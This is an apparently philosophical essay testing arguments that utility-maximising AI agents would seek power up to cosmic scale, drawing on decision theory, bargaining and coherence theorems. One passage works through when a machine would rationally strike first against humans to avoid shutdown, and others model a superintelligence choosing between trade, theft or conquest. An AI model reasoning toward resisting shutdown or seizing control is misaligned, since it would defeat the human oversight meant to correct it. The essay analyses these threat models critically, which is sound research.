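Having several goals is not enough to block the inference, though. An agent that wanted both paperclips and staples would have two reasons to rob the bank and none to refrain. The inference fails in Thorstad's own case because robbing the bank conflicts with some of his goals, and he gives those goals enough weight. He recognises that an agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or the total value from some other goal might grow until it outweighs that harm, which he calls *rapid swamping*. For example, an agent that counts a harm as −100 and each new factory as +1 would cause the harm to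 get 101 factories, but not to get ten.

Thorstad doubts that people will build agents with such extreme priorities. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model he described as far from the best available, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This is some evidence that a system can interpret a crude instruction in light of other values. But it is weak evidence of how a system would act, because asking it about a plan doesn't test what it would do if it could carry out the plan and doing so would serve its task.

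The third claim also requires agents to want a very large amount of control, and writers disagree about that. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that accumulating extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than accumulating a moderate amount, but argues that for many open-ended goals it would.

Even if the paper is right, the extreme option may be the worse one to pursue. Suppose an agent's position is worth 0.5. A modest expansion would raise it to 0.8 and has a 95% chance of success, while a bid for total control would raise it to 1 and has a 60% chance. If failure is worth 0 in both cases, the modest plan has an expected value of 0.76 and the extreme one 0.6. The agent should therefore seek the modest expansion, even though total control is the outcome it would most like. The extreme plan would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above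 76%.

### Agents that dislike seeking power

Thorstad says that most people would not want to rule the world even if they could, because the prospect is unappealing in itself. An agent could also dislike seeking power, regardless of how it felt about having power. Tarsney's guarantee for every agent with a preference does not hold for such agents.

Tarsney replies that the dislike need not change what we should expect of an agent whose preferences we don't know. Such an agent is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. These possibilities balance, so the usefulness of power still makes the agent more likely than not to choose it.

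How much this reply preserves depends on how strongly the agent likes or dislikes seeking control. Suppose more control would add a net 0.1 to the agent's utility before counting this taste. If the taste is equally likely to add any amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the agent seeks control with probability 60%. If the range is −5 to 5, the probability falls to 51%. Tarsney's claim that the agent is more likely than not to seek power remains true in both cases, but with strong tastes it has almost no predictive value.

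If the other costs instead exceed the gain by 0.1, the same tastes from −0.5 to 0.5 leave only a 40% chance that the agent seeks control. Symmetrical tastes therefore can't support premise 4 when the attempt is a net loss before tastes are counted.

We also rarely know so little about an agent's values. Many people find power over others distasteful, and the designers of a machine can try to give it the same distaste. Tarsney allows that real artificial agents might predictably have values that disincline them to seek power. But a narrow aversion may restrain an agent less than its designers hope. An agent that only minds lying can look for an honest route to power, and the more routes it has, the more likely it is to find an honest one.

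### When losing an option helps

So far the rule has accounted for other people only through q. They can also respond to the agent merely having an option, as the drivers who saw Dan's bus did.

The economist Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he says he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself.

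In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, so he will refuse it. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, she accepts that price. The buyer does better because he has made higher prices too expensive for himself.

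A shortage of resources can have the same effect without any planning. Schelling mentions governments that can't collect taxes or control their balance of payments, and so receive aid they wouldn't get if they could manage their own resources.

In another of his examples, two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for only one. Game theorists call a similar conflict *Chicken*. Eva and Finn drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives their utilities.

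| | Finn swerves | Finn goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Eva swerves | 3 each | Eva 1, Finn 4 |
| Eva goes straight | Eva 4, Finn 1 | 0 each |

If Eva expects Finn to swerve with probability p, her expected utility is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, if she swerves and 4p if she goes straight. The two are equal when p is 1/2. The same holds for Finn, so if both drivers swerve half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This is the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium. Each driver's expected utility is 2, and the chance of a crash is 25%.

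Now suppose Eva's steering wheel comes off and Finn sees her throw it out of the window. She can no longer swerve, so Finn gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. He swerves, and Eva gets 4, which is twice her expected utility when she still had the option to swerve.

The proof that a larger set of lotteries is never worth less applies only if every lottery in one position is also available in the other. Eva's case isn't a counterexample, because neither of her two sets of lotteries contains the other. With her wheel, and with Finn swerving half the time, she can swerve and get an even chance of a double swerve or of giving way alone, go straight and get an even chance of winning or crashing, or mix the two. None of these options gives her more than a 50% chance of winning. Without her wheel she wins for certain, but she can't bring about the double swerve.

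The proof would apply if Finn failed to notice that Eva had lost her wheel. Suppose he then swerves only 30% of the time. Swerving would have been worth 1.6 to Eva, and going straight is worth 1.2, so losing her wheel lowers her expected payoff by 0.4. Schelling makes the same point about bargaining, where a bargainer who commits gives up flexibility for nothing unless the other side can see and understand the commitment.

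Eva would also be glad to be able to throw her wheel away, as long as no one else could do so and she could still choose to keep it. That ability adds a valuable lottery to her set. Gaining it increases her control, and she then gives up control by using it, but both changes are good for her. So an agent that maximises expected utility need not aim for the widest range of lotteries at every moment, since it may give up a wide range to get one very good lottery.

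The advantage can disappear if both drivers can do this. Suppose each must decide whether to throw away the wheel before seeing the other's decision. If neither does, they play as before and expect 2 each. If only one does, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, they crash. In the symmetric equilibrium, each throws the wheel away with probability 2/3. Each driver's expected utility falls from 2 to 4/3, and the chance of a crash rises from 25% to about 47%, so both are worse off than when neither had the option.

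Schelling warned of the same danger. If two bargainers commit themselves by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and the sale then falls through. The seller may also pay the third person to release the buyer from the bet. Binding oneself is therefore useful only when the other side can see the commitment, can't undo it and hasn't already committed itself.

### Binding a later self

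In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax, so that he can listen while they row past.

The rope removes options, but again neither set of lotteries contains the other. Suppose hearing the song and getting home is worth 1 to Ulysses, getting home without hearing it 0.7, and death 0. If he stays untied and listens, he will steer for the rocks. His best plan without the rope is to plug his own ears too, which is worth 0.7. With the rope he gets 1. An untied man could physically hear the song and sail on, but Ulysses can't bring about that lottery by deciding on it now, because he won't keep to the decision.

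Ulysses has himself tied to the mast to restrain his own later self. Tarsney assumes that agents keep their goals and go on maximising, which rules out such a conflict between earlier and later selves. An agent like that could listen to the Sirens untied and still sail home, so the rope would add nothing. Carlsmith likewise includes, among the conditions for an agent to seek power, that it is coherent enough over time to carry out a plan.

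Self-binding carries its own risk, and the break-even rule applies to it too. If there is a 10% chance of a storm that will sink the ship unless the captain is free, the rope is worth 0.9, still more than the wax at 0.7. If the chance of a storm is above 30%, Ulysses should use the wax.

An agent that expects its goals to change has a similar reason to be careful about gaining control. Suppose a woman plans to leave her fortune to a hospital but expects to become a gambler by sixty. Doubling her savings may only double her gambling losses. If she is right about her future self, she would do better to put the money in a trust she can't break.

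### Rivalrous and shared control

Tarsney's deferential friends ordering pizza show that control need not be *rivalrous*, since one friend's complete control over the toppings takes nothing from another's.

This is possible because Tarsney defines control by what an agent can bring about given how other people are actually disposed to act. Suppose instead that Mia insists on mushrooms, Leo insists on olives, and they can order only one topping. At most one of them can have the power to get their way whatever the other does. Tarsney concludes that when agents want different things and won't defer, control must be at least partly rivalrous, so an agent that seeks control will also seek, to some extent, to reduce others' control.

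"Partly" covers a wide range. If Mia and Leo can afford two pizzas, their disagreement no longer matters. Two travellers can share a map, but they can't both take the only seat left on the last train. Other people may also be a source of options. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off possibilities by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

Even when one party can gain control only at another's expense, fighting for it is wasteful. Suppose two shipping firms both want a harbour worth 10. If they fight for it, each spends 3 and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5 − 3 = 2. If they divide the harbour equally without a fight, each gets 5. Any division that gives each firm more than 2 is better for both than fighting. They may still fail to agree, since each wants the larger share and may commit itself to demanding it.

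Fear can also lead to a fight that neither side would otherwise choose. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a version of the break-even rule to ask when a machine would find it worthwhile to remove human control. It argues that rational people who expect the machine to turn against them will try to shut it down first. Suppose the machine values peace at 0.8, victory at 1, and defeat or shutdown at 0. If it has a 50% chance of winning, a confrontation is worth 0.5, so it should prefer peace. But if it thinks people are 60% likely to shut it down while it waits, waiting is worth only 0.32, and it should attack. In this example, it should attack whenever it puts the risk of shutdown above 37.5%.

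The reactions of others can therefore strengthen the case for seeking control as well as weaken it. They make an attempt less likely to succeed, but they can reduce the value of staying put even more. Both sides in this example would benefit if they could visibly give up the option to strike first, because that would make a promise not to do so believable. Eva, by contrast, used her commitment to make a threat believable.

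Trade is another alternative to a contest, even between unequal parties. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that is stronger than humans, does not share their goals, and must choose whether to trade for what it wants from them or steal it. The paper argues that the superintelligence's choice depends on its incentives. In the model, a patient superintelligence may even have to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal, and the worst outcome for humans occurs only if three conditions hold at once. The paper also cites economists' findings that people cooperate in many settings without a state to enforce agreements, but people seldom differ in strength as much as the parties in the model.

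A simpler example shows why patience matters. A raider lives near farmers who harvest 10 tonnes of grain a year. If he steals one harvest, they leave and he gets nothing more. If he trades with them, he gains 4 tonnes a year after paying for what he takes. Suppose his utility is proportional to grain, and he gives each year's grain 90% of the weight of the year before. Stealing is then worth 10, and trading is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Trading is better whenever that percentage is above 60%.

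The raider could also conquer the land and farm it himself. Suppose this costs 20 whether or not he wins, that victory brings him 9 tonnes a year, worth 90 in total, and that defeat ends all trade. If q is his chance of winning, conquest is worth 90q − 20, which exceeds the 40 he would get from trade only if q is above two-thirds. If machines could do the farming and reduced the cost of conquest to 5, q would only have to be above one-half. If victory were also certain, conquest would be worth 85, more than twice as much as trade.

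## Checking the step to cosmic scale

Premise 5 is that the gain from more control outweighs the downsides of acquiring it at every scale, up to the reachable universe. The premise is false for a particular agent if there is even one scale at which the next step isn't worthwhile. For example, a raider who can easily conquer one valley should take it, but he may have no use for the next one.

People usually gather far more than they need to live, and Bostrom thinks much of this comes from a wish for status, friends and influence. He argues that a machine without these social motives would not necessarily stop at a modest amount of resources, because with mature technology it could use matter and energy for almost anything else.

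Whether the agent wants any of those uses depends on four properties of its goal: how much the agent's utility rises as its resources grow, whether it cares about distant places, whether it cares about distant times, and whether it gives a benefit less weight for being delayed. These properties can occur separately. For example, a monk who wants his abbey to stand forever cares about all future times but only one place. A general who wants every province to salute him tomorrow cares about many places on a single day.

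### How utility grows with resources

Let r be the resources an agent controls, and u(r) their utility to the agent. The agent can keep r = 9 safely or gamble on getting r = 10²⁰, with r = 0 if the gamble fails. If u(0) = 0 and gambling has no other downsides, then under the break-even rule the agent should gamble only if the probability of success is greater than u(9)/u(10²⁰).

| Utility function | u(9) | u(10²⁰) | Success probability needed |
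|---|---|---|---|
| r/(r + 1) | 0.9 | almost 1 | above about 0.9 |
| log₁₀(r + 1) | 1 | 20 | above 0.05 |
| √r | 3 | 10¹⁰ | above 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| r | 9 | 10²⁰ | above 9 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The agent in the first row already has 0.9 and can never get more than 1, so it should gamble only if it is very likely to win. The agent in the last row should stake everything even if its chance of winning is no better than that of a fair coin landing heads 63 times in a row. The first utility function is *bounded*, meaning it never rises above some fixed number, and the other three are *unbounded*.

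The first three agents all get less from each additional unit than from the one before, but this alone does not make them cautious. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* roughly describes such an agent as one that eventually barely wants more resources. That fits the agent with u = √r when it is buying resources one unit at a time. But the same agent should accept a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning 10²⁰ units at once.

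A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee caution either. The function r/(r + 10¹⁸) also never exceeds 1, but an agent with that function gets almost no utility from its first nine units and should gamble on any chance above about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the reachable universe contains only 10²⁰ units, even u = r is bounded in practice. The agent in the first row is cautious because it has already gained most of the utility it could ever get.

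Some writers want to build this kind of caution into artificial agents. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues for training them to value each additional unit of resources less, whatever their final goals. Such an agent would, for example, take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. People could then pay it not to rebel. In the first row, a gift of ten units raises the value of the safe position from 0.9 to 0.95, so the agent now needs a 95% chance of success to justify gambling. In the last row, the same gift only raises the chance the agent needs from 9 × 10⁻²⁰ to 19 × 10⁻²⁰. Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain an agent that is almost certain to succeed. This is also true in the first row, where even the cautious agent should gamble if its chance of success is 99.9%.

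The bounded agent may also be able to expand without gambling. With u = r/(r + 1), one more unit of r adds about 1/(r + 1)² to its utility. If acquiring each unit also reduces its utility by 10⁻⁶, it should stop at about r = 1,000. If the reduction is only 10⁻¹², it should continue to about r = 1,000,000. If there is no reduction, it never has a reason to stop, although everything beyond r = 9 adds only 0.1 to its utility in total.

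### Distant places, distant times and delay

Bostrom argued that an agent concerned only with its home planet could still use distant matter to plan for the planet and protect it. But the matter is useful to this agent only if it has some effect at home, and a probe sent to a star a hundred light-years away can't bring anything back in less than two hundred years. A deadline on a local goal therefore limits how far away useful matter can be, however strongly the agent wants to achieve the goal. An agent that wants a good harvest within the next five years can't use anything more than two and a half light-years away, which rules out every star except the Sun.

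Discounting has a less obvious effect. Suppose a probe launched T years from now costs c at launch and brings a benefit b after a further d years. If the agent multiplies the weight of costs and benefits by γ for each year of delay, where γ is between 0 and 1, the value of the launch today is

γᵀ(γᵈb − c).

The launch date T affects only the factor in front, which is always positive, so if a launch is worthwhile now, a similar launch in a hundred million years will be worthwhile too. Bostrom uses this to answer the suggestion that an agent that discounts the future must eventually stop expanding. The future resources count for very little today, but so does what the agent will use to get them.

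Discounting does limit d, the time between the cost and the benefit. If γ is 0.99 and the benefit is a million times the cost, the launch is worthwhile only if the benefit arrives within about 1,375 years. An agent that values resources wherever they are can expand from the edge of its territory in short hops, so it never has to wait that long. But if the agent can use the resources only at home, each shipment takes longer than the last, and it should stop expanding at a radius of about 690 light-years.

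An agent may also intend to expand forever and still be unwilling to risk much for it today. Bostrom estimates that, where matter is evenly spread, the settled region would gain resources at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the time since the first launch. For an agent with γ = 0.99, more than 99% of the present value of those gains would come in the first thousand years. It should therefore refuse to give up even 1% of that value now to secure all later gains.

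### Making sure that a goal has been met

Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips was meant to show that an agent might not stop even after fully achieving its goal. The agent can never be certain that it has made 32 proper paperclips. If success has a utility of 1 and anything else 0, its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. More tests can always raise this probability a little, because the agent can replace any clip that fails.

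Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it made a mistake, and each test has a 90% chance of finding and correcting any mistake that remains. The first test raises the probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the clips for good, the agent should run four tests and stop, because the fifth would add less than a millionth. If the chance of ruin is one in a trillion, it should run ten, and inspecting 32 paperclips ten times does not require the resources of a second planet.

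More tests of the same kind can't remove every doubt, since the agent's camera or memory might be faulty. New instruments would help, and they take more resources, so the calculation doesn't rule out Bostrom's conclusion. But if the agent has already succeeded with probability p, nothing it does can add more than 1 − p to its expected utility. Further effort is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds what the agent gives up to get it.

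An agent with p = 0.999999 can raise p by at most one in a million. If seizing a power station to run more tests is more likely than that to provoke someone into destroying the clips, the agent should not seize it. An agent without rivals would not face that danger but might create others. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. A colony a thousand light-years away would wait at least two thousand years for an answer from home and might begin to pursue other goals. Both the benefit and the danger of founding the colony may be tiny, and no general argument establishes which is greater.

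Bostrom's reply works best for agents with a single goal, because they have no better use for their time. Once Ana is sitting in the church, she could go outside to check that she is at the right wedding. But she would miss part of the ceremony, and she also wants to talk to her relatives. She should stay in her seat unless she has a real reason for doubt.

The limit matters much less when p is low, which it can be even for a modest goal. Suppose the gardener wants her ten hectares to survive for the next ten thousand years, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something destroys them. The garden has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long. If she could reduce the yearly risk to one in a million, the chance would rise to 99%. So she could have a strong reason to seek control over everything that might threaten the garden in that time, even though she wants very little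 land.

### Absolute and near-absolute power

No position can be better for an agent than absolute power, no matter how its utility grows with resources. Tarsney thinks nobody is likely to have exactly this power. It may even be impossible, for example if we describe outcomes in enough detail or if a rational agent should never be certain about the world. He therefore relies on the fact that small changes in an agent's probabilities change its expected utility only slightly. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.99. If its best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst 0, its expected utility is at least 0.99. Near-absolute power therefore improves the position of every agent whose expected utility is now below 0.99.

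Tarsney concludes that such power will tempt most maximisers, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. How many should try for it depends on their chance of success. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agents' present positions are spread evenly between the two. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, a fraction q of the agents should try. With a 95% chance of success, 95% of them should try. If twenty equally strong agents compete and only one can win, each has a 5% chance, and only the 5% with the worst positions should try.

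This is one reason Tarsney expects his results to predict much less in a world of many comparable agents. He compares it to human society today, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power is also risky and often means giving up a quiet private life. Agents in such a world will often choose between positions that his definitions of power don't rank, so we can predict little about what they will do from the usefulness of power.

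Absolute power in this argument also doesn't require any particular amount of territory. It is power over the outcomes on a given list, so if the list contains only different ways of running a village, an agent can have absolute power without leaving the village. The result supports cosmic control only if the outcomes on the list differ in what happens across the cosmos and the agent cares about those differences.

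### Vast payoffs at tiny probabilities

An agent with u = r always has a use for more, and it values each additional unit equally, however much it already has. It seems ideal for premise 5 but creates problems for premise 1.

Suppose someone tells this agent that it could get 10⁴⁰ units if a very unlikely physical theory is true. The agent should give up its safe nine units if it thinks the chance of success is above 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰. However small a probability it assigns, a large enough prize would make the gamble worthwhile. Its choices can therefore depend on possibilities it almost completely disbelieves.

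A game that goes back to a letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713 takes this to its limit. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units if that happens on toss n. The expected number of units is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which exceeds every finite number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains why this seems absurd. An agent that maximises the expected number of units should pay any finite price to play, although it has a 75% chance of winning no more than four units. It would also prefer another turn to whatever it had just won.

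The objection that nobody could pay the larger prizes works only if the agent is certain of it. If the agent is certain that no prize can exceed 10²⁰ units, the game is worth only about 67 units to it. But if it gives any probability above zero to the full game being on offer, the expected value is still infinite, because that probability is multiplied by an infinite value.

An agent with bounded utility avoids this problem. With u = r/(r + 1), the game has an expected utility of about 0.76, the same as 3.2 units for certain, so the agent should keep its nine units. The mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed a bounded solution in 1728, saying that twenty million coins were worth no more to him than ten million. The economist Kenneth Arrow later argued that we should take a rational agent's utility function to be bounded, because only this avoids the paradox. That doesn't seem to show that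 an agent can't have an unbounded goal, since a goal can lack an upper limit even if this causes problems in decision theory. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover accept that the game's value is infinite. They point out that the full game is better than any version that stops after a fixed number of tosses, and that the values of these shorter games rise without limit.

A deeper difficulty is that the game conflicts with the axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the standard axioms for expected utility, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, imply that utility is bounded, and continuity is the crucial one. The conflict appears when we apply continuity to lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Let A be the game, with prizes measured in utility, B ten units of utility for certain, and C nothing. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity then requires that the agent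 prefer B to some gamble that gives a small enough chance of A and otherwise C. But any such gamble has infinite expected utility, however small the chance of A, so the agent prefers it to B. The agent that most clearly supports premise 5 therefore can't satisfy all the axioms used to defend premise 1, unless we exclude lotteries like this one.

### Lotteries with no expected utility

Some lotteries don't even have an infinite expected utility. In the *Pasadena game*, the player again tosses a coin until it lands heads, but the prizes alternate between gains and losses. The first three are 2, −2 and 8/3, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The expected value is then

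1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ….

The terms sum to about 0.69 when added in this order, and to about 0.35 if we repeatedly add one positive term and then two negative ones. We can get any total by choosing a suitable order. The lottery doesn't specify an order, so it has no expected value, and an agent that compares only expected values can't rank it against anything.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that a similar problem may affect every moral choice. He considers a view on which lives matter equally wherever and whenever they occur, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in those lives, and the best option has the highest expected value. He models the distant future as a growing number of isolated settlements, each of which may die out or found another. The expansion of the universe separates them, so a disaster in one can't reach the rest. The total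 number of years the settlements last is finite but may be enormous, and life in them may be good or bad on average.

In this model, the probability of very large totals falls too slowly for the expected value to converge. The good possibilities contribute positive infinity and the bad ones negative infinity, so their sum is undefined. If we give the model any probability above zero, the expected value of every option we have is undefined too. We then can't use expected value theory even to rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, or to judge two identical breakfasts equally good.

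Wilkinson is writing about moral value, which an agent's own utility need not resemble. Ana's wedding, for example, has nothing to do with distant settlements. If an agent's utility is bounded, every lottery also has a finite expected utility. The mathematical problem does carry over to an agent that gives such a model some probability and whose own utility adds up events throughout space and time without discounting or an upper limit. An agent that wants only more paperclips has no negative values to consider, but it might then assign infinite expected utility to all its options, which would not help it choose between them.

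One of the solutions that Wilkinson considers is to convert moral value into a utility that grows more slowly for very good and very bad outcomes. He would rather keep expected value theory and extend it. His proposal, *Invariant Value Theory*, works on the outcomes of a lottery arranged from worst to best. Let v(P) be the value of the outcome a fraction P of the way along. We leave out a small fraction ε at each end, add up the rest, and see what the total approaches as ε shrinks:

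IV = lim ε→0 ∫ v(P) dP, taken from ε to 1 − ε.

Suppose a lottery has a 1% chance of a gain above 31.8, a 0.1% chance of one above 318, and so on without end, with the same chances of equally large losses. Its expected value is undefined. But if we leave out equal fractions at each end, the gains and losses always cancel, so its invariant value is 0. Adding 5 to every outcome raises the invariant value to 5. When the possibilities are skewed towards good or bad, this total may not converge either. For such cases, Wilkinson compares two lotteries by subtracting one's outcome from the other's at each fraction P before leaving out the ends, which lets him rank options that change the probability of survival or of a good future.

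Critics may call it arbitrary to leave out the same fraction at both ends. Wilkinson replies that no other way of taking the limit always gives a symmetrical lottery the value at its centre. That is a good reason if we already think that equally likely gains and losses should cancel, even when they have no upper limit.

Under this repair, if the distant future leans towards the good, the slightest increase in its probability is worth more than any finite benefit now. An agent with an unbounded goal of this kind would give up everything it had for a tiny increase in its chance of a vast future that it liked. If more control always increased that chance, the agent would have reason to seek control on the largest scale. But its choices would depend on tiny differences in probability, which are the hardest to estimate. Wilkinson allows that more complicated models of the future might produce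 lotteries that even his theory can't compare.

His extended theory also violates independence, so mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others may change which of the two an agent prefers. Wilkinson thinks this may be acceptable, because no theory can keep independence in such cases without giving up another very plausible principle. But an agent that chooses this way no longer maximises expected utility in the sense of premise 1.

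## Checking whether agents that do not maximise can be exploited

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes its four axioms, so a separate argument is needed for why an agent should satisfy them. The usual argument is that an agent that violates them is open to a money pump, in which a trader could take its money and give it nothing in return. On this argument, capable agents don't waste resources, so they will come to satisfy the axioms and maximise expected utility. If that is right, premise 1 is a prediction about capable agents and not just a stipulation about the word "rational".

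In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley traces the claim to Omohundro. According to Thornley, Omohundro's 2007 paper set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. In 2008, Omohundro wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by the expectation of a utility function, unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources without benefit.

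Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, developed the idea in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He asks why a machine should care that expected utility is popular with academics, and answers that a family of "coherence theorems" leads to expected utility. He says each theorem shows that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in a corresponding way.

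### Going round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A.

| Trade | Agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 0 |
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

The agent is back where it began, 3 poorer, and willing to make the same trades again. No utility function fits its preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

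A person could have such preferences without being foolish. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so she prefers one lump to two, and two to three, to limit her sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because she likes sweet coffee, she prefers three to one.

The agent in the table loses so easily because it treats every trade as its last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, makes this objection. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance, and that the trader leaves once the agent refuses one. The agent can then reason backwards from the last offer. If it held B, it would pay for A, so accepting the second trade would leave it with A at a total cost of 3. It would rather have C at a cost of 1. So it accepts the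 first trade, refuses the second, and keeps C, which it prefers to what it started with.

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a money pump that also works on agents that plan ahead. The agent holds A and knows that a trader will make it up to three offers. The trader leaves once the agent accepts one.

1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
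3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus 1. If the agent prefers A to B by more than 1, it pays 1 to keep A, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can make the agent pay more than $1 million, if adding the same small sum to every option never changes its preferences.

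The agent could still avoid the money pump if it counted "A, when I could have had A for free" as a different outcome from plain A, and disliked it. Gustafsson replies that once the agent can no longer keep A for free, the lost chance is a sunk cost, and caring about it for its own sake is irrational. This seems reasonable, but it restricts what a rational agent may care about, so even the case against circular preferences, the strongest of the money-pump arguments, needs more than consistency.

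### What the theorems assume

A comment under Thornley's essay gives a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps has no such circles. Suppose the agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds. If it would pay 5 to move from world 1 to world 2, and 3 to move from world 2 to world 3, it must demand at least 8 to go back to world 1. Otherwise someone could make a profit by trading with it through all three swaps.

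Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only circles of strict preference, whereas an expected-utility maximiser must satisfy all four axioms. The proof also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every swap. He then goes through the results that people usually cite as coherence theorems.

| Result | What it assumes | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Axioms about preferences | The agent's preferences fit expected utility |
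| Dutch book arguments | No set of bets that guarantees a loss | Degrees of belief follow the rules of probability |
| Cox's theorem | Axioms about degrees of belief | Degrees of belief behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences, and no policy that another dominates | The policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

None of these shows that an agent must maximise expected utility just to avoid sure losses. The complete class theorem comes closest, since one policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley thinks Omohundro also overlooked completeness, and so mistook the absence of circular preferences for transitivity.

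The commenter replied that every theorem has assumptions and that nobody lists them all when summarising one in plain English. The two came to agree on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. A later defence, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), uses an agent whose actions each lead to a known next state, and considers the values of states at one final time. That setting contains no lotteries, so it can't by itself support an axiom about them.

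### An agent that can't compare everything

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose a woman must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't help her decide, so she has a *preferential gap* between them. If she were indifferent, as she might be between two pots of $10, an extra dollar would settle the choice.

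Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. She prefers A+ to A, but cannot compare B with either. No utility function u fits these preferences. Since she prefers A+ to A, u(A+) must be greater than u(A), but since she has no preference between B and either of them, u(B) would have to equal both.

She starts with A+. A trader offers her B, and she may accept, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B. He then offers her A for B, and again she may accept. She has now lost a dollar. But her preferences don't force her to make either trade. If she stops after the first, she has only exchanged an egg and a dollar for an album.

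Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which makes the loss impossible. The woman turned down A+ when she took the album. The egg alone is worse than A+, so she refuses it and keeps the album. Following the rule doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it reasons backwards. Suppose the agent can take X now or continue to a choice between Y and Z.

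- It continues only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
- Suppose Y is worse than X. The rule then excludes Y and leaves Z.
- This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z.
- In that case X would be better than Y and Y better than Z, so by transitivity Z would also be worse than X.
- Both Y and Z would then be worse than X, and the agent would not have continued.

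The rule can fail when the agent lacks advance knowledge. Suppose a thief unexpectedly takes the album, and the woman can then have either the egg or the egg less a dollar. Both are worse than the A+ she turned down, so the rule would exclude both, even though she should obviously take the egg. But her loss comes from the unexpected theft, not from a fault in her preferences.

### A pump for agents that take precautions

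Gustafsson offers the best-developed defence of completeness as a requirement of rationality. He accepts that the simple pump with the egg and the album fails, and builds another from a principle of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't give up a sure option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything better.

Suppose the woman holds the egg, and her gap is wide enough that a few dollars make no difference. She knows she will get up to four offers and that the trader will leave once she accepts one.

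1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. If she refused the third, she might end up paying $1 for an album she could have had for nothing, and she couldn't get anything she preferred to the album. As a precaution, she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg less $2, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1, although refusing every offer would have left her with the egg for free.

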